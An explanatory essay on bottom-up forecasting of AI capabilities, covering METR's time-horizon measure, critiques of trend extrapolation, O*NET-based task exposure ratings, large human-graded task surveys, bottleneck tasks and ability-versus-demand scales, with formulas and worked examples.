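# Forecasting AI capabilities from the bottom up: by task, by ability and by mechanism

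## What a bottom-up forecast is and why anyone would want one

In a bottom-up forecast of AI, the forecaster splits a capability into parts, judges each part separately, and combines the judgements into a probability or a date. For example, to predict when an AI system could do a machine-learning researcher's work, a forecaster might list the tasks the researcher does in a month and estimate when a system will be able to do each one. Many published forecasts instead use trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster takes one aggregate measure, such as the average score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems), and extends its past trend into the future.

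Extrapolation is quick and easy to check, so a forecaster needs a reason to make a bottom-up forecast, which is slower. The best-known curve in the field illustrates several reasons.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task in this sense is a piece of work with a stated result that someone can judge done or not done. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, which ran from one-second questions about software to programming projects of up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length. AI systems then tried each task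 about eight times. For each system the researchers fitted

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The fit supplies $h$ and $\beta$. When $t$ equals $h$ the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon, while $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The result measures difficulty. It does not measure how long a system can work unattended, and METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new values, that AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

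The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues extended the line and projected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but warned that the trend might change and might not hold on real work.

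In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons on 228 tasks and gave three doubling times: 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The choice among them matters a great deal. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in that table. A working month is 31 times longer, or just under five doublings. At 196 days per doubling the line reaches it in July 2028, at 131 days in September 2027, and at 89 days in February 2027. A forecaster who wants 80% success must wait longer, because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, which adds two to two and a half doublings. (The 80% figures are not quite separate evidence. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) points out that one two-parameter curve produces both, so that a model which improves on its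 hardest tasks can see its 80% horizon fall.)

The measured trend also depends partly on the choice of tasks. The new suite cut the estimated post-2023 doubling time from 165 days to 131, although the two sets of models largely overlapped. METR attributed the change to a slightly different spread of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Growth in a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The leading models crossed that range between GPT-4, at under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, so some of their apparent speed in those years may come from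 measuring progress in human time.

### Where the measure runs out

A test can't distinguish between systems that pass all of it. In the January 2026 suite, 31 tasks took eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the rest. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 already ran from 170 to 729 minutes. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also added a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." By then, extrapolating to week-long or month-long tasks meant extending a curve whose newest points METR considered unreliable.

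METR responded with a harder test, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to the rest of the title, those capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". The new suite contains much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is between the two faster figures of January.

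So the curve has survived with a higher ceiling, but it is unclear how long that ceiling will last. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the top systems score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked and revised. A five-year forecast may well extend past the point where the benchmark it relies on is still useful.

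### What one number leaves open

Even below its ceiling, a time horizon does little to help a forecaster predict which tasks AI will be able to do next, because a model's success can vary widely across tasks that take people similar amounts of time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

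The same unevenness appears in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents had a 46% success rate in October 2026 on internal research tasks of two to four hours. By kind of work, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. A company deciding which of these jobs to hand over needs the breakdown. The spread is wider still outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the organisation's method to other fields, including self-driving and the operation of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth from very different levels. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

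A forecaster also can't tell from the curve when it will bend. METR declines to fit a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential and tiny differences in the data would move the predicted plateau enormously. An upward bend is equally hard to predict. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was by then improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own development, though with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR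 considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. But if the finding is right, a forecaster who extended the old slope in October 2025 would have expected about half the progress that followed. To do better, that forecaster would have needed to judge how much AI was about to help with AI research, which is one part of the process that produces the curve.

Another, simpler reason to split a forecast into parts is that two people who each write down a judgement for every part can at least find where they disagree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI even when they agree on definitions.

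### The case against relying on extrapolation

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, goes further than any of these complaints. He accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict how fast AI will improve at tasks it already does at some minimal level. He objects to using it for tasks that AI cannot do at all, or does very badly. Scores on those tasks are near zero, and a straight line through them may put success decades or centuries away, which he considers absurd because benchmark scores do not move in straight lines. Forecasters with no trend to extrapolate tend to assume that future AI will do what present AI does, only better and more cheaply, plus a few related tasks.

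Erdil's best evidence is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 of what AI could and could not do. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were the most discussed AI abilities nine years later. Erdil expects most of AI's economic value to come from tasks it cannot yet perform, so he thinks forecasts based on its current abilities will be far too low.

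One forecast Erdil criticizes is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the figure as follows. About 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to language models. Exposure is a rating of how far AI could speed up or perform a task, not a measurement of whether it does. About 23% of exposed tasks would be worth automating, a share that comes from a study of computer vision. That leaves 4.6% of tasks. A 15% cost saving on each means a productivity gain of 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%, and 4.6% of 17.6% is about 0.8%. Erdil calls this a reasonable estimate for better language models but a poor one for whatever AI will be in a decade.

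The example is a problem for bottom-up forecasting too, because Acemoglu's estimate is itself bottom-up. It starts from a list of tasks, takes a rating for each and multiplies the results. Splitting a capability into parts doesn't protect a forecast from error if the forecaster judges every part by the AI systems available at the time.

Erdil would start from what a task inherently requires. The human brain shows that about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, 10<sup>24</sup> operations of training and a lifetime's worth of data are enough for any cognitive task people can do, given a good enough learning algorithm. For most tasks, AI developers can already supply everything except the algorithm. He assumes that the computation needed to find it is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what the field has used so far, perhaps 10<sup>30</sup> operations, and 10<sup>45</sup>,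 his upper limit for what evolution could have used. If the field's cumulative total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those fifteen orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

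Very little data constrains a calculation like this. Erdil puts past computation anywhere between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> operations, and starting from the lower figure only changes the 20% to 16%. But the even spread across orders of magnitude is an assumption, the halving is a round number, and nobody has a set of past cases to check either against. A wrong doubling time shows up within months, whereas a wrong guess about how much computation it takes to find an unknown algorithm could go uncorrected for a decade.

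Some of the failures Erdil lists also look like failures of his own preferred method. He quotes an influential 2013 economics paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who expected computers to do well where a programmer could specify the problem. That was a reasonable claim about how software worked at the time, but deep learning, in which systems learn from examples without hand-written rules, made it obsolete. Erdil's argument establishes that a flat line near zero is weak evidence of a long wait, but it helps much less in estimating how long the wait will be.

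### Ways of taking a capability apart

Bottom-up forecasters try to find parts small enough that some evidence bears on each. They cut in four main ways.

The first way to divide a forecast is by task. For example, someone forecasting automated AI research might give one date for when AI will be able to launch a training run and another for when it will be able to monitor one.

A forecast can also be made by ability. An ability is a property of a system, such as reasoning or memory, that helps to explain its success on many tasks. The forecaster also needs each task's demand level, which is how much of an ability the task requires on a fixed scale. For example, if reviewing a long contract demands a lot of memory and hardly any mathematics, the date when AI can do it depends on progress in memory.

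A forecaster can also work by gap, meaning a difference between what a benchmark tests and what the real job requires. For example, one might estimate when AI systems will be able to complete METR's clearly specified, automatically scored tasks, then add time for them to handle work with vague goals and colleagues to consult. These gaps can be large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on roughly 16-minute tasks inside OpenAI (after his upward adjustment) and 9-minute tasks inside Google. Benchmark-based estimates of these task lengths are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

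The last way to break down a forecast is by step, using milestones, which are the intermediate results a system must reach to finish a longer task. Suppose an intruder must break into a computer network, gain an administrator's rights and then copy a file. If the chance of reaching each milestone is 80% once the one before has been reached, the whole attempt succeeds 51% of the time. When a task has many small steps, it is easier to use a hazard rate, the chance that an attempt fails in the next unit of work given that it has not failed yet. A time horizon already implies something about that rate.

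Reasoning from mechanism, which means working out how training, data and hardware produce an ability, can support any of these. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a system by rewarding good results, and it works best where a computer can check the answer. A forecaster would therefore expect systems to become good at coding and mathematics before they become good at choosing a research direction. METR's November tests fit that expectation. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

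### Inside view and outside view

Forecasters have an older distinction between the inside view, which means reasoning from the particular mechanisms and details of the case at hand, and the outside view, which means reasoning from how similar cases, or similar forecasts, have turned out. Bottom-up forecasts and trend extrapolations can each use either view, so the two distinctions are different even though they sound alike.

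The three dates for month-long tasks come from extending trend lines, which is an outside-view step because it relies on past growth and ignores what caused it. But a forecaster who chooses the 89-day line over the 196-day one because developers changed how they train models in 2024 is using the inside view, and that choice moves the forecast date by 17 months.

A bottom-up forecast can also consist of outside views. The forecaster could split a job into ten abilities, find a benchmark for each, and extend each trend separately without any theory of how the systems work. If every system scores near zero on a task, the forecaster could instead look up how long earlier benchmarks took to go from near zero to saturation and use that spread of times as the estimate. This is one way to answer Erdil's objection without guessing what unknown algorithms would require, but it depends on the new task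 resembling the old ones, and someone has to judge whether it does.

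## Fixing the target, listing the tasks and judging each one

A bottom-up forecast needs a target precise enough that two people could later agree on whether an AI system had reached it. "AI will be able to close a small firm's monthly accounts by 2028" leaves open which tasks are included, what standard the accounts must meet, how much the work may cost and how much a person may help. A checkable version might be that by the end of 2028, a system on general sale can produce monthly accounts from a twenty-person firm's bank statements, invoices and receipts. The firm's outside accountant must accept the accounts without correction at least 19 times out of 20, and the work must cost less than a bookkeeper charges and require no more than fifteen minutes of anyone's help. The forecast date would be earlier if a bookkeeper could correct the draft, and later if the system also had to phone suppliers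 about missing invoices.

### How far definitions move the date

Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues report that in one 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". By comparison, prediction markets and models based on computing power put artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people) in the 2030s, less than two decades before 2047.

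Katja Grace and her colleagues, who ran the survey, asked one question about every task and another about every occupation. In both they asked what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. That wording doesn't support Sarma and colleagues, who attribute the later date partly to deployment because they read full automation as requiring firms to adopt the technology. Since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that could do all the tasks ought to be able to do all the occupations, so respondents seem to have pictured something harder when they thought about whole jobs. The 69-year gap between their answers is a reason for caution about using dates for a job's tasks to predict a date for the whole job.

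Sarma and colleagues also give two different definitions of high-level machine intelligence. One is machines outperforming people at every task, and the other is systems that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. A system as good as the average accountant, lawyer and programmer might meet the second definition but fall far short of the first.

A target should also specify a stage of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues separate a capability's first appearance, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in widely used products and its measurable effects on the economy. Sector-wide productivity gains in US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect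 on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

### O*NET, the usual list of tasks

With the target settled, the forecaster needs a list of tasks. Most researchers take theirs from O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It covers around 900 occupations and lists what workers in each one do, about 19,000 tasks in all. One entry for tax preparers, for example, covers preparing tax returns for individuals and small businesses, or helping to prepare them. O*NET also surveys workers about their tasks, and researchers use the answers to turn ratings of tasks into a score for an occupation:

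$$\varepsilon_k = \sum_i \pi_{k,i}\,\beta_{k,i}$$

where $\beta_{k,i}$ is the rating of task $i$ in occupation $k$, and $\pi_{k,i}$ is the task's weight. The weights in each occupation add up to one. Their exact choice seems to matter little. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, weighted each task by the share of workers who reported doing it, and got nearly identical scores from simple averages and from weights for importance or frequency.

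O*NET has drawbacks as the basis for a forecast. Some entries describe one activity and others a chain of them, and the list doesn't show which tasks must be done correctly before others can start. It also describes existing work, so a forecast that starts from it can show old tasks disappearing but not new ones arriving. In their research review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) say they know of no academic study that systematically predicts new occupations.

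### Frey and Osborne's classifier

The best-known forecast to use O*NET judged whole occupations. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the paper that Erdil quotes, Frey and Osborne asked how many US jobs computers could take over. Working with a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 of 702 occupations that they felt sure about and labelled each by hand as automatable or not. They then described every occupation by nine O*NET variables for bottlenecks, the kinds of work they expected to be hardest for computers, such as finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. Using these variables and the 70 labels, they trained a classifier, an algorithm that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases, and used it to assign each of the 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.

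Occupations with a probability above 0.7 employed 47% of US workers. The probability measures how closely an occupation resembles those the group had labelled automatable, though many readers took the result as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear. The probability doesn't include a timeframe, and Frey and Osborne suggested only that automation might be possible in perhaps a decade or two, so the forecast is hard to score even thirteen years later.

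*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as the template for many later estimates of automation risk, despite concerns about how it measured that risk. The method's use of bottleneck variables was a rough early form of matching jobs to ability profiles. But every probability depended on 70 judgements about the computers of 2013, and the classifier could only extend those judgements to other occupations. If the group was wrong about originality, for instance, the error would affect the estimate for every job that needed originality.

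### The exposure rubric

In *GPTs are GPTs* (*Science*, 2024), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues asked a narrower question about each individual task, which was whether a language model could halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Human annotators and GPT-4 sorted the tasks into classes.

- **E0:** a language model could not achieve this.
- **E1:** a language model could achieve it alone, for example through a chatbot.
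- **E2:** a language model could achieve it only with additional software built around it.

A further class, E3, covers tasks that would require the model to handle images. Most later researchers use the version of the score in which an E1 task counts as 1, an E2 or E3 task as one half, and an E0 task as 0.

The weight of one half for E2 tasks is a convention, and it can determine the result. Suppose a job consists of 20% E1 tasks, 60% E2 tasks and 20% E0 tasks. Its exposure is 50% with the usual weight, 20% if E2 tasks count for nothing and 80% if they count in full. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) rated the O*NET tasks again with seven openly available models and found that most of the difference between their labels and the 2023 labels was in the E2 class. Their main index showed fewer exposed workers than the original index at the usual weight, but more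 when only E1 tasks counted.

Mouchel and colleagues regard the weight as a normative choice that data can't settle, which seems right for a measure of exposure today. But an E2 rating also contains a prediction that someone will build the missing software. When that will happen and how much it will cost are factual questions, so a dated forecast should treat them separately from the weight.

An E1 rating is also a strong claim, because halving the time a task takes doubles output per hour. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled experiments with generative AI and 15–30% in field experiments. If productivity means output per hour, even a 60% gain saves only 37.5% of the time. The experiments tested older models, and AI may save much more time on some tasks than the average suggests, but the gap is still a reason not to treat the 2023 ratings as a record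 of what AI could deliver at the time.

### Rating tasks at successive stages of AI

Dominski and colleagues supply the dates that Frey and Osborne left out. They divide recent progress into four stages, starting with machine learning before generative AI. They date each of the other three by when people began using it widely at work: March 2023 for chatbots, January 2025 for reasoning models (which work through a problem in many steps before answering) and January 2026 for agents (which carry out multi-step work with software tools).

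They first had a language model split 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks and estimate each subtask's share of the task's time. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then judged every subtask at every stage. They estimated how much of the time AI could save ($A$), whether AI could finish the subtask to a professional standard without a person ($B$), and whether people kept an advantage because the subtask needed physical presence, personal trust, legal authority or tacit expertise ($C$). The instructions for $B$ are a useful model for specifying human help in any forecast: a supervisor's brief check does not count against AI, but a draft that someone must substantially revise does. Each rating becomes a percentage of the task's time, and the score is

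$$E = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[A + B + (100 - C)\big].$$

For the tax-return task, the subtasks were gathering the client's documents (20% of the time), computing taxable income (25%), entering the data (20%), reviewing the return (15%), talking to the client (12%) and authorising the return for submission (8%). Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the three raters, gave these ratings.

| Stage | Time saved ($A$) | Finished by AI alone ($B$) | Human advantage ($C$) | Score ($E$) |
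|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier machine learning | 21.1% | 0% | 80% | 13.7 |
| Chatbots | 37.8% | 0% | 80% | 19.2 |
| Reasoning models | 48.1% | 0% | 20% | 42.7 |
| Agents | 55.1% | 80% | 20% | 71.7 |

The score more than doubles between chatbots and reasoning models, although AI still can't finish any subtask alone. Nearly all of that rise comes from the rater judging that people no longer have an advantage in gathering documents, computing income and reviewing the return. At the agent stage, four yes-or-no answers change at once, and the share of subtasks that AI can finish alone rises from 0% to 80%.

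The instructions may explain much of that jump. The raters saw only the task, its subtasks and a description of each stage. Dominski and colleagues described reasoning models as needing a person to drive the workflow, and agents as able to execute workflows independently. A rater that applied those descriptions would give much the same answers as the table, without adding evidence about how well real agents prepare tax returns. To extend the method into the future, someone would have to guess what a fifth stage will look like and when it will arrive, and those two guesses would largely determine the forecast.

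Across all occupations, the average score rises from about 12 before generative AI to 45 for agents. Computer programmers gain 65 points and dishwashers 9. As a check, Dominski and colleagues compared the scores with the share of workers in 141 occupations who said they used generative AI at work. The rise in exposure up to reasoning models had a correlation of 0.74 with use, almost the same as the 0.73 for Eloundou and colleagues' much simpler ratings. The extra detail therefore did little to improve predictions of AI use.

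Anthropic's measure of what people use Claude for cannot be used to find tasks that the 2023 rubric wrongly placed in E0. Mouchel and colleagues point out that the measure counts a task as used only if the rubric gave it a score of at least one half, so a task in E0 is recorded as unused however often people use Claude for it.

### How much depends on the rater

Eloundou and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 66% of labels and that small changes to the prompt changed its ratings. Henseke and colleagues varied only the rater, giving nine language models the same instructions and the same 1,100 combinations of a task and an occupational group. They then weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each task was in their own jobs. The share of British jobs with an exposure score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

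The models' rankings matched far more closely, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between pairs of models. Rerunning the same model hardly changed its ranking, but switching to another version from the same company changed the ratings as much as switching to another company's model.

Labour economists often need only a stable ranking, because they compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones. A forecaster can use the ranking to guess which tasks AI will master first, but not to tell whether AI has mastered them yet. Henseke and colleagues found that averaging the ratings of all nine models raised the reliability of the scores from 0.75 to 0.96, so a similar panel would probably give similar answers, but averaging would not remove any error that all nine share.

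In the work by Dominski and colleagues, the three models' ratings differed most on how much agents add, which is the most recent progress and the step a forecaster would most want to extend. OpenAI's model gave the highest average score at the earliest stage and the lowest at the agent stage, while Anthropic's did the reverse.

Splitting tasks into subtasks also changes the scores. When Dominski and colleagues asked the same models to judge each task as a whole, the average score at the agent stage fell from 47.1 to 32.6 for Anthropic's model, from 42.7 to 33.7 for Google's and from 40.9 to 38.9 for OpenAI's, possibly because a list of subtasks leaves out the work of fitting them together. Whole-task ratings were also much coarser, with 44 different values for time saved from Anthropic's model compared with 726 for subtasks, and they predicted AI use slightly less well. This gives the subtask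 method a modest advantage in ranking tasks, but it does not show that its higher scores are correct.

### Testing AI on thousands of tasks

A forecaster can avoid many of these problems by giving AI the task and asking someone who knows the work to judge the result. A study from MIT's FutureTech group, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), did this for 6,648 O*NET tasks.

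They began by having GPT-4 rate the O*NET tasks, and kept the 62.6% where it estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of the tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed. For each example, five of 41 language models each wrote an answer of up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation checked that the example was realistic, estimated how long the work would take a person, and scored the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view them. They did not know that AI had written the answers. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the initial data because of failed attention checks, implausible times and similar problems, and ended up with 60,845 evaluations.

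A score of 7 meant that the answer met the minimum requirements without edits, 8 meant that it matched an average worker's, and 9 meant that it was better. Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. So the success rate for the same answers could be 60% or 27%, depending on the standard the forecaster chose at the start.

Success fell only slowly as tasks got longer. The fitted curve for answers that scored at least 7 was

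$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.02 - 0.27\,\log_{10} T$$

where $p$ is the chance of success and $T$ is the time a person would need, in minutes. It gives 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the number of successes per failure.

Mertens and colleagues measured progress using the best models of each period, whose success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. (This 60% is separate from the 60% average over all 41 models.) If the log-odds of success keep rising at the same pace, the success rate will reach 88–97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task. The projections for the higher standards are 85–96% for average quality and 78–91% for superior quality.

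Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound, because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power as quickly and improvements in algorithms may slow. The trend comes from only six quarters of data. All 41 models came out by August 2025, so the survey doesn't cover the newer agents that companies adopted in 2026. Those agents could have moved success above or below the projected line.

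### Crashing waves and rising tides

The slope of the curve determines what progress looks like to a worker. Mertens and colleagues call progress "crashing waves" when the curve is steep, meaning that AI almost always succeeds on short tasks and almost always fails on long ones. As models improve, tasks just beyond their reach quickly go from near-certain failure to near-certain success. Progress is a "rising tide" when the curve is fairly flat and success improves gradually on tasks of every length.

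METR's test results look more like waves. Mertens and colleagues fitted the results of Kwa and colleagues on the same scale and found a slope of −1.08. With that slope, making a task ten times longer would cut the success rate from 60% to about 34%, compared with 53% using the slope from the MIT survey.

This difference also makes the two sets of doubling times hard to compare. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which they place at the upper end of existing estimates. But a rise in success from 60% to 70% over 15 months adds 0.44 to the log-odds, and a tenfold increase in task length subtracts only 0.27. Models would therefore reach the same success rate on tasks about 43 times as long after those 15 months, a doubling roughly every 2.8 months. With METR's steeper slope, the same rise would give a doubling time of 11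 months. For this reason Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates. At a pass mark of 80%, the longest feasible task in their data never exceeded about five minutes.

Giving each task its own date is less informative if progress resembles a rising tide. In the survey, the log-odds of success rose by about 0.35 a year. At that pace, the longest tasks in the sample (about five days, starting at 44% success) would reach any given success rate about 2.7 years after the shortest (about six minutes, starting at 67%). Raising the pass mark from 80% to 95% would delay every task by 4.4 years, so the choice of standard would matter more than whether a task takes minutes or days. If progress resembles crashing waves, a forecaster who knows how hard each task is can say much more about which will come first and how far apart they will be.

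Mertens and colleagues examined several explanations for the flat curve. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data hardly changed its slope, and the workers' time estimates would have to be off by an implausibly large factor, typically 5.5, to account for the difference. They think the difference more likely comes from the kinds of work, since METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with definite answers.

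The survey's format may also have contributed. A person might spend most of a ten-hour task finding documents, asking colleagues and trying things out, but the prompt already contained the necessary information and the answer was limited to 700 words. That would make long tasks easier for AI without shortening the workers' time estimates. The researchers note that most answers fell well below the word limit, which suggests that the limit was not the main problem. But this doesn't show how AI would have done without the information it was given.

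The survey excludes by design purely physical tasks, opening and editing files, using other software and long exchanges with other people. Models had their highest success rate, 69%, on installation and repair work, but that figure covers only the parts of those jobs that a model can do in writing. Their lowest rate was 49.8%, on legal work. Success rates on real work can vary more than this within a single field, as OpenAI's figures for its coding agents showed. Broad improvement in written answers is therefore weak evidence that agents will improve evenly across the tasks of a job.

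### When one task holds up the rest

Even an accurate success rate for every task doesn't settle whether AI can do the job. Suppose someone has tested an AI system on the five tasks involved in closing the small firm's monthly accounts, with the following results (the figures are invented).

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Collect the month's bank statements, invoices and receipts | 98% |
| Record each transaction in the right category | 95% |
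| Reconcile the books with the bank statements | 80% |
| Make month-end adjustments, such as adding costs for which no bill has arrived | 93% |
| Prepare the final accounts | 97% |

The average of 92.6% makes the job look closer to automated than it is, because the system makes mistakes in reconciling the books one month in five. Reconciling means matching each recorded payment with the bank's records and explaining any difference. When the system gets this wrong, the adjustments and the final accounts start from the wrong balances. The firm therefore can't rely on the accounts more than 80% of the time, however well the system does the other tasks, and the chance that all five tasks succeed is lower still.

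The average can also make the wrong improvement look better. If developers perfected the other four tasks and left reconciliation at 80%, the average would rise to 96%, but the books would still fail to match the bank one month in five. If they instead raised only reconciliation, to 95%, the average would be slightly lower, at 95.6%, but the books would fail to match only one month in twenty. An owner who wants to stop checking the books would much prefer the second system.

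If the firm keeps its bookkeeper and she reconciles the books herself, AI can still save her time on the other tasks, though its weakest task limits the saving. An average weighted by hours is a sensible way to estimate how much time she saves. If AI has to do the whole job without her, the date for the job can't be earlier than the date for its slowest necessary task. The forecaster therefore has to decide at the beginning how much human help to allow.

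Weighting tasks by time doesn't remove the problem. In the example from Dominski and colleagues, authorising a tax return took only 8% of the time, but nobody can submit the return without it. Mouchel and colleagues told their raters to base each label on the bottleneck that takes up most of the task's time, so that a minor part that AI can speed up doesn't decide the result. This rule can still miss a quick bottleneck, such as a signature. Tests of complete projects, such as the Remote Labor Index, avoid the issue by judging the finished work.

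Firms can sometimes remove a bottleneck without better AI. Our imaginary firm could connect its accounting software to the bank, so that fewer payments need matching by hand, or have a person handle only the discrepancies the system can't explain. Mertens and colleagues expect many jobs to change in this way, with AI taking the tasks that suit it and workers keeping the rest. To judge whether a particular job could change like this, a forecaster would need to know which of its tasks depend on which. O*NET doesn't record that, so the forecaster would have to ask someone who does the job.

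## Describing tasks by the abilities they demand

An exposure rating combines a judgement about what a task requires with one about what AI can do, so researchers have to redo it whenever AI improves. A forecaster can instead score tasks and AI systems separately on the same scales. Each task gets a demand level for every ability it needs, and each AI system gets a level for those same abilities. Comparing the levels gives a prediction even for a task nobody has tried on that system. The demand levels also stay useful for longer, since work usually changes more slowly than AI.

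Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, illustrate the idea with a high jumper. We can't predict her next jump from the fact that she has cleared 85% of her attempts unless we also know how high the bars were. If we know that she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three. An average benchmark score has the same limitation as the 85%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a US school mathematics competition, but that figure doesn't help predict which problems the model will solve, as Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025).

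### Ability minus demand

AI systems rarely have a limit as sharp as the jumper's, so the usual formula makes success gradually less likely as demand rises:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\text{ability}-\text{demand})}}$$

Here $P$ is the chance of success and $k$ sets how quickly it falls as demand rises. A system's ability level is the demand level at which $P$ is 50%. Suppose, for illustration, that $k$ is 1 and a system has an ability of 4. It has a 73% chance of success on a task with a demand of 3, and a 27% chance on a task with a demand of 5. If $k$ were 2, the chances would be 88% and 12%, so a forecaster has to estimate $k$ from test results.

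METR's time-horizon curve has the same form. The logarithm of the time horizon takes the place of ability, and the logarithm of the time a person needs to do the task takes the place of demand. But METR uses one scale for every task, whereas ability-based methods use several.

### Eighteen scales

Zhou and colleagues built 18 demand scales for tasks that consist of text. (Their paper later appeared in *Nature*, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by the company, whose researchers took part.)

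- **Eleven cognitive scales:** attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, forming concepts and abstractions, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and spatial reasoning.
- **Five knowledge scales:** applied sciences (including medicine, law and business), formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, and everyday knowledge.
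- **Two scales for other sources of difficulty:** atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared before on the internet or in textbooks and tests, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs.

Volume accounts for questions that are hard only because they are long. Ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one, but they don't require better arithmetic. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is how often a random guess would fail, which is 75% for a four-option multiple-choice question.

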